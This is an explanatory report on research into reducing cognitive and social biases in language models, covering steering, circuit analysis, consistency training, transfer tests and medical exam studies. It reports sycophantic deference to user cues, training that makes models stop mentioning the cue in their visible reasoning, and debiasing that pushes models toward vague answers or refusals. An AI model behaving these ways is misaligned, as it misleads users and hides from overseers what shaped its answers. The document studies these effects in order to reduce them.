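3. Choose a layer and a strength α. Huang and colleagues tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three layers of each model.
4. While the model answers, replace each internal state *h* in that layer with *h* − α*v*.
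5. Measure the bias again, and test unrelated abilities *at the same layer and strength*.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so *v* is (1, 0). With α = 1.5, a state of (2.5, 4) becomes (1, 4). Real models have thousands of numbers in each state, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Reading a bias and causing it

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the activations to identify which of the two prompts the model was given. The probes were right 97.8% of the time on average, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgment biases.

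This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, only one prompt in each pair contained a debiasing instruction, and the probes scored above 99% even in the first layer, apparently by detecting that instruction. The revised pairs match in length and structure, but their advice still differs, so the probes may be detecting the advice rather than a bias.

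A better test of causation is to change the learned direction and see whether this lowers bias more than changing a random direction does. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 on average, and random directions lowered it by 0.113. Random directions did better in three of the eight combinations of model and bias family, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Directions learned from one family also worked about as well on the other families. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in general. This can lower the bias score without improving the answers, because a model too damaged to react to the prompt would get a perfect bias score on the judgment questions.

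At the best settings, steering reduced bias by 26% to 32%. Judgment and information biases needed strong steering, in Qwen's case at the first layer, while social and response biases needed less. Both models have 80 layers and all the best settings were at layer 15 or earlier, although Huang and colleagues describe the difference as a contrast between early and middle layers.

The tests of ability, on 25 benchmarks, mostly used much weaker steering than the main results:

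| Model and bias family | Layer | Strength, main result | Strength, ability test | Bias reduction in ability test (%) | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 15 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama, information | 10 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 15 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 15 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgment | 0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
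| Qwen, information | 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities in tests that used steering 16 to 30 times weaker than the steering behind the main results, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can remove a quarter of Llama's bias without reducing its abilities. In a preliminary test, accuracy on ten trivial questions, such as the capital of France, fell to zero at strengths of 1.0 and above. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its scores by 19.0 points on average, and by 50.5 points on a set of medical exam questions. Qwen's results for social and response biases are the most promising, since bias fell by about 15% with little loss of ability.

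### Locating anchoring inside a model

Steering shifts a whole layer at once. A more precise remedy would act only on the parts that carry the bias, which first have to be found. In June 2026, Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts that carry anchoring in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They gave the models 100 estimation questions with nine options each, after a sentence about a number on a slot machine. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. They measured how far the correct option was ahead of the anchor:

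*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

They then ran the control prompt, kept a small set of the model's internal connections as they were, and set the rest to their values from the anchored prompt. Suppose the correct option leads by 4 without the anchor and by 2 with it. If keeping 5% of the connections at their control values gives a lead of 3.8, those connections recover 90% of the difference (1.8/2).

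Selected connections recovered the lead much better than selected components, such as single attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism). On a summary score from 0 to 1 that is higher when fewer parts recover more of the lead, the best method for selecting connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the methods for selecting components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on pathways through the network rather than on a few biased parts. The most important connections were in the middle and later layers of Qwen but earlier in Llama.

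Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, keeping the top 5% of connections in base Qwen recovered 92% of the lead. When Owusu and colleagues instead kept the connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version, base Qwen recovered only 29%. A remedy aimed at particular connections would therefore need retesting after further training. The study didn't test such a remedy, and it covered only multiple-choice questions.

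The evidence for a specific cause is stronger for answers that follow a hint. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four cues that point to a wrong option, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%, a clearer difference from the random control than the CogBias directions showed.

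Resetting heads this way is useful as a test but not as a practical remedy, because it requires running the prompt without the cue, and a developer who has that prompt can just use the model's answer to it. The heads also contributed only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

The origin of this mechanism is less settled. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues attributed the susceptibility largely to alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant. The October paper found the heads already present in pretrained models. It also found that most base models can barely answer questions in chat format, which makes them look resistant to cues in that format. When the base and tuned versions both read plain text, the apparent increase in susceptibility after tuning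 reversed or disappeared in three of four models. However, finetuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. Even harmless finetuning is therefore a reason to measure biases again.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a trigger. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version known as BCT. The model first answers a question without the trigger. The developer then adds the trigger to the question and finetunes the model to give its original answer *y* anyway, by minimising

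−log *p*(*y* | prompt with trigger)

The model supplies its own training answers, so nobody has to know which ones are correct. Chua and colleagues used OpenAI's finetuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only trigger in training was a user's suggested answer, which the researchers chose at random so that it was sometimes right. They then tested the model on new tasks and eight other biases. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. The control model had extra training on its own answers to prompts without triggers.

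| Trigger | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly labelled example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

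BCT reduced the trained bias by 86% and the others by 37% on average. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in the 37% reduction, so some of it came from the extra training alone. Training with only one phrasing of the suggestion reduced the other biases by just 20%, so varying the wording also helped.

BCT barely affected the order effect. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because an order effect involves no added text for the model to learn to ignore. Swapping positions is therefore still necessary for a model trained with BCT.

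Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal states. ACT minimises the squared distance between the model's states when the trigger is present and the original model's states when it is absent. Unlike BCT, it requires access to the weights. They tested both methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two reduced sycophancy about equally, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on MMLU. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 generally gave worse results than training on the model's own answers.

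Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching the internal states could reduce sycophancy. While Gemma 2 2B read the prompt with the user's opinion, they copied in its states from the version without the opinion. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86% when they copied every layer, but only to 65% when they copied one. This suggests steering a single layer may miss much of the effect.

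### Side effects of consistency training

BCT can hide a bias from people who read the model's reasoning. It trains the model to reproduce a whole answer written for a prompt without the biasing cue, and such an answer never mentions the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They found that in cases where a cue had changed the answer, BCT made both models mention the cue much less often.

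Their alternative, rate matching (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning to reward only how often the model gives the answer the cue points to. If *p* is that rate with the cue and *p*₀ the rate without it, each reply earns

reward = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

where *T* is 1 if the reply gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the rates are 40% and 5%, a reply with the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reasoning itself earns nothing, so the model has little incentive to stop mentioning the cue.

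RMCT mostly preserved these mentions, although GPT-OSS made fewer of them for the bias used in training. RMCT reduced that bias less than BCT did, but on the other biases it matched BCT for Llama and did better for GPT-OSS. It needed 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT. However, each question required 128 replies with the cue and 128 without, or 16,384 replies across all the questions.

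Consistency training makes models less responsive to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a fourth method that matches attention patterns. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. But on questions the models had answered incorrectly without a suggestion, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The two reductions differed by −2 to +7 percentage points.

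Prompts against herding produced the same trade-off. It arises here because a model can always satisfy the training goal by ignoring the cue. How much harm this does again depends on how often the cues are right. Gupta and colleagues tried changing BCT's training answers to account for whether the cue was correct, but this mostly weakened the remedy. They point to Wang and colleagues, who instead used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right, but the method requires knowing the correct answers.

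How well the methods worked also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, every cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the bias. Using cues in four positions during BCT training made BCT work for cues at the end too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the start. When the researchers reset the attention heads identified in their earlier work, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. Training had therefore reduced the cue's effect, but the models still used the same mechanism.

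Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the trigger. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models that don't. They first finetuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, which made the models confirm wrong answers too. On average, ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT raised it by 10.0, but BCT lowered the rate in 7 of 20 runs, so its result could be chance. The models were already sycophantic, so the answers they were trained to repeat were often sycophantic too. Developers should therefore check a sample of the model's answers without the trigger before training on them.

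## Testing whether a remedy carries over, and what it costs

Consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, but one version of it made models that were already sycophantic worse. A good test result therefore says little about how a remedy will do elsewhere. A remedy may have to carry over to four kinds of change:

| Transfer to | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | The phrasing of the trigger or the question | "Most of the team prefers the first bid" becomes "The first bid is the favourite here" |
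| New tasks | The decision, the answer format or the setting | The assistant compares job candidates instead of bids |
| New models | The language model | The provider replaces the model with a newer one |
| Other biases | The kind of trigger | A remedy for herding also reduces anchoring, or makes it worse |

A remedy that carries over to one kind of change may not carry over to another. BCT, for example, reduced several biases it wasn't trained on but did little to reduce order effects.

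### A test plan

Suppose a purchasing department wants its assistant to stop favouring whichever bid the team is said to prefer. The proposed remedy is a line telling the model to judge bids only on price, quality and delivery. The department could test it as follows:

1. Set two limits before testing. Here, the remedy must cut the bias by at least 10 percentage points and must not lower accuracy by more than 2 points when the prompt mentions no preference.
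2. Write the test items and hold some back. Divide them by template, because a random split puts near-copies of the same item on both sides.
3. Adjust the remedy on the development items, then stop changing it.
4. Run the held-out items with and without the trigger, and with and without the remedy (four conditions in all).
5. Repeat this on a task that played no part in development.
6. Return to the original task and change only the model.
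7. At every stage, count unusable answers and run a smaller set of paired tests for other biases.

The number of questions the department needs depends largely on the accuracy limit. If the remedy changes whether the answer is right on a share *d* of *n* questions, the test can rule out losses more than about 1.645√(*d*/*n*) above the observed loss. With *d* = 5%, ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 340 questions even if the observed loss is zero. The invented results below use 500 questions per test and include 95% intervals for the reduction in bias.

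| Test | Bias before | Bias after | Reduction | Accuracy lost | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development items | 30 | 8 | 22 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Held-out items, new wordings | 28 | 12 | 16 (12 to 20) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| New task, job candidates | 26 | 17 | 9 (5 to 13) | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| New model, original task | 5 | 3 | 2 (−2 to 6) | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The remedy passes on new wordings because the whole interval for the reduction lies above 10 points and the largest plausible loss is below 2. The reduction is smaller than on the development items, which is expected because the department picked the version that did best on those items. The remedy probably helps with job candidates too, but the test doesn't establish that it helps enough.

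The new model shows so little bias that no remedy could reduce it by 10 points. The department should drop the instruction for that model. Measuring the new model's bias first would have saved half the calls.

The department should retest after any update to the model, even if the product name stays the same, since Gupta and colleagues found that later tuning can change how models respond to cues. If the department uses the held-out results to improve the remedy, those items become development items and it needs new held-out items.

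### New tasks and conversations

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests transfer between datasets on a small scale. Its training method uses an LLM judge to detect biased examples. A model trained this way on BRU, the set of trap questions described earlier, answered 100 anchoring questions from another dataset. It got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the original model (*p* = .001). Some of the benefit carried over, but the questions seem to have had two options, and if so, the trained model still did worse than random guessing.

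An earlier message in a conversation can also change the size of a bias. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models, most of them from 2024. They took scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues and scored each one with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that expressed one of the nine biases. They used 300 scenarios for each of the 81 pairs of measured and expressed bias, for a total of 24,300 cases. The table shows the average absolute bias score for four of the models.

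| Model | No earlier message | After a neutral message | After a biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased then lowered the score by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, the researchers would have seen only the net increase of 0.051 and might have attributed it to the user's bias.

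The kind of bias in the message made little difference. An anchored message did not reliably increase anchoring more than other biases in any model, and the same was true of messages showing other biases, which suggests that models were not picking up specific biases from users. The bias being tested mattered more. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take, grew in all eight models, while anchoring and confirmation bias hardly changed. A developer should therefore choose remedies for the biases the model shows on the task rather than those its users show.

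These scores ignore the sign, so they would also have risen if the earlier message had only made answers more erratic. The experiment did not test a remedy, but it gives developers of chat assistants a reason to repeat their paired tests after at least one ordinary user message.

### Tests in medicine

Medical exams offer a harder test of prompts that ask a model to be vigilant. In one such test, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2026) gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, all four-option and in the style of the American radiology board exam. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage, with some figures from *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an account by the journal's publisher, RSNA.

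| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 59.5 |
| With a confident, expert-like statement | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| With a hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| With a striking but misleading fact | 80.4 | 19.9 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the models did worse than chance on questions with images under all three biased prompts. They seem to have followed the misleading text over the picture, not just been confused by it.

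The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, a "bias audit", they told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on questions with images. In the second, they showed the model one example of a biased prompt that led to a wrong answer and told it to avoid the same error, which raised accuracy by 4.0 and 24.9 points respectively. If these gains are averages over the three biased prompts, the audit recovered about 47% of the lost accuracy on text questions and 37% on questions with images, while the example recovered 34% and 58%. Neither remedy was consistently better. A hospital would still need to check that they do no harm on ordinary questions.

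*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024) found a similar result. It introduced BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions with added bias cues. The three remedies it tested improved accuracy but did not fully restore it.

Vigilance was even less reliable when a patient gave the misleading information over several turns. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play patients who were convinced of a wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it. After three rounds of conversation, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.8% with these patients and 82.3% with neutral ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 25.0% and 64.0%. Three prompts, including one that told the model to separate the patient's opinions from objective facts, gave small and inconsistent improvements.

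Having a second model, o1-mini, read the whole consultation and give the final answer raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. The benefit may come from using a model that took no part in the consultation, from longer reasoning, or from o1-mini being better at medicine. Giving the record to a new copy of the same model would help separate these explanations.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. That alone is weak evidence of deference, because each question had three wrong options, and random errors would match the patient's choice a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, although the patient's slanted account of the symptoms could have caused some of it.

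### New models

A remedy may fail to transfer to a new model because that model has a different problem. *HALF* (2025) tested several models on BiasMedQA. OpenAI's o4-mini lost only 1.9 points of accuracy on average when the questions contained bias cues. DeepSeek V3 lost 25.1 points with cues about how frequent a condition is and 19.9 with claims that others agreed. GPT-4.1 lost the most with status quo cues, at 9.8 points, but Claude 4 lost only 3.0 with the same cues. A remedy for frequency cues could therefore help DeepSeek V3 considerably, but on o4-mini almost any accuracy lost to the remedy itself would outweigh the benefit.

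The direction of a bias may be more consistent across models than its size. Kraishan found that four of six biases had the same direction in all the models tested, but that their size varied between model families. Kraishan therefore recommends auditing each deployed model separately for each bias, in both directions.

A bias direction used to steer one model may not work in another. Huang and colleagues compared the directions they found in Llama and Qwen using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.01. Both models' internal states contain 8,192 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Probes that could identify a biased prompt in one model were right 49.7% of the time in the other, no better than guessing.

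These results rule out copying a direction from one model to the other, but they don't show that the models represent bias differently. Each model's internal coordinates are arbitrary, so the same representation could have unrelated coordinates in the two models. Comparing the directions would make sense only after aligning the coordinate systems.

Steering nevertheless reduced bias at similar rates in both models. Across 248 pairs of measurements, the correlation was 0.62, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of "shared functional organization". A simpler explanation is that much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general, as the results for random directions suggested. The reductions in the two models would then rise together whatever the directions represent.

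A developer can reuse the procedure for finding a direction on a new model, but must learn the direction again and choose a new steering strength. Qwen, for example, needed much weaker steering than Llama against social and response biases.

### Other biases

Raj and colleagues tested whether debiasing a model on one stereotype helps with others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B only on examples about gender, then measured its bias on other dimensions, such as race and religion. Bias on these dimensions fell by up to 14.8, which the paper reports as a percentage in one place and as percentage points in another. It is probably a percentage, because the paper's detailed results are percentage reductions from the original model's bias. A bias score of 20 would fall to 17.0 if the figure is a percentage, but to 5.2 if it is in percentage points.

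Some transfer is plausible because none of the five procedures names a particular group. For example, "Attend to the person instead of the group" applies as well to religion as to gender. All five reduced bias on the unseen dimensions, though the strongest was positive contact, which has the model invent an anecdote. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have become better at producing answers that suit the benchmarks. They also tested only stereotypes in one small model, not anchoring or framing.

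The BCT experiment by Chua and colleagues provides stronger evidence that a remedy can transfer between different *kinds* of bias. But most of the untrained biases that BCT reduced came from misleading text in the prompt, as the trained one did, which probably made the transfer easier.

Reducing one bias can also increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four remedies to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One was a prompt with an instruction and examples of fair statements, two changed the models' activations, and the last edited their weights. They aimed each remedy at one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four kinds of bias on StereoSet. The targeted bias sometimes fell, but the remedies frequently increased another bias or made the models less coherent.

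Their overall score combines the two outcomes:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

LMS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. SS is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotyped sentence to the opposite one, and the ideal is 50. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If a remedy brings SS to 50 but lowers LMS to 75, the combined score rises to 75, even though the model now prefers the meaningful sentence much less often. Developers should therefore report LMS and SS separately.

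Small test sets also make spillover hard to measure. The religion part of StereoSet has only 78 items, so an SS near 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points. An apparent trade-off between gender bias and religious bias in a single model could easily be chance. The pattern across many models is better evidence.

### Removing the trigger or asking for vigilance

Removing a trigger should transfer better than warning the model about it. Deleting a team's stated preference removes its effect for any model and any task, regardless of the bias's strength or direction. A warning depends on the model's estimate of how far the trigger has shifted its answer, and the accuracy of that estimate can vary by model or task.

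The direct evidence comes from Christian and Mazor's comparison of blinded prompts with instructions. On the scholarship decision, an instruction turned GPT-4.1's preference for men into one for women. Qwen2.5-7B shifted the other way, from favouring women to favouring men, after an instruction not to discriminate. The instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of models, but it shows how hard it is to predict an instruction's effect.

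Removing a trigger still depends on finding it, and that ability may not carry over from one model to another. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of the blinded prompts it wrote under the instruction to ignore race and gender, compared with a third for GPT-4.1. A fixed rule in code behaves the same with every model but misses phrasings that its author didn't foresee. Remedies that change the model are also limited by how well the bias can be detected. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, training reduced a bias more when the judge was better at detecting it (rank correlation 0.84).

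Christian and Mazor's experiment covered two models and one kind of decision, and the researchers knew in advance which facts to hide. A full test would involve developing a deletion rule and a warning on the same items, then comparing them on new wordings, a new task and a new model. There is good reason to expect the deletion rule to carry over better, but no one has yet run this test.

### Comparing the costs

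The table counts the model calls needed to answer one request. An ordinary answer takes one call. The side effects come from the experiments described earlier, except for lost evidence and invented details, which are expected risks.

| Remedy | Calls | What can get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a detail or balance the wording with a fixed rule | 1 | The prompt loses evidence if the detail was relevant |
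| Warning | 1 | The model overcorrects, or loses accuracy on some judgments |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1, with more tokens | Some persuasive cues gain influence |
| Swap two options | 2 | Some pairs have no stable winner |
| Guided revision | 2 | The model may invent details about a person |
| Generate the opposite wording (DeFrame) | 4 | The new wording may change the question's meaning |
| Self-adaptive rewriting, one round | Up to 4 | Some edits may harm ordinary prompts |
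| Activation steering | 1 | Other abilities fall, by up to 19 points on average in Qwen |
| Consistency training | 1, after training | Correct suggestions lose influence too |

Two remedies with the same effect on bias can have very different effects on accuracy. Raj and colleagues found that some earlier methods reached the same low bias as guided revision but lost much more accuracy on reasoning questions. They suggest these methods encourage vague answers or refusals, much like the overcorrection on BBQ.

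The balance also depends on how often the trigger occurs, because a remedy reduces bias only on requests that contain the trigger but can lower accuracy on all of them. If *t* is the share of requests with the trigger, *r* the reduction in biased decisions on those requests and *a* the loss of accuracy on all requests, then

net errors avoided per request = *tr* − *a*

assuming that a biased decision and an ordinary mistake do equal harm. Suppose a remedy prevents 16 biased decisions per 100 requests that contain a team's preference, and causes one extra mistake per 100 requests of any kind. If only 5% of requests mention a preference, it prevents 0.8 biased decisions per 100 requests and causes 1 new mistake, so the assistant would do better without it.

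Applying the remedy only where the trigger occurs still prevents 0.8 biased decisions per 100 requests but reduces the mistakes it causes to 0.05. If the remedy needs an extra call, targeting it also cuts extra calls by 95%, provided a simple check, such as a text search, can find the trigger.
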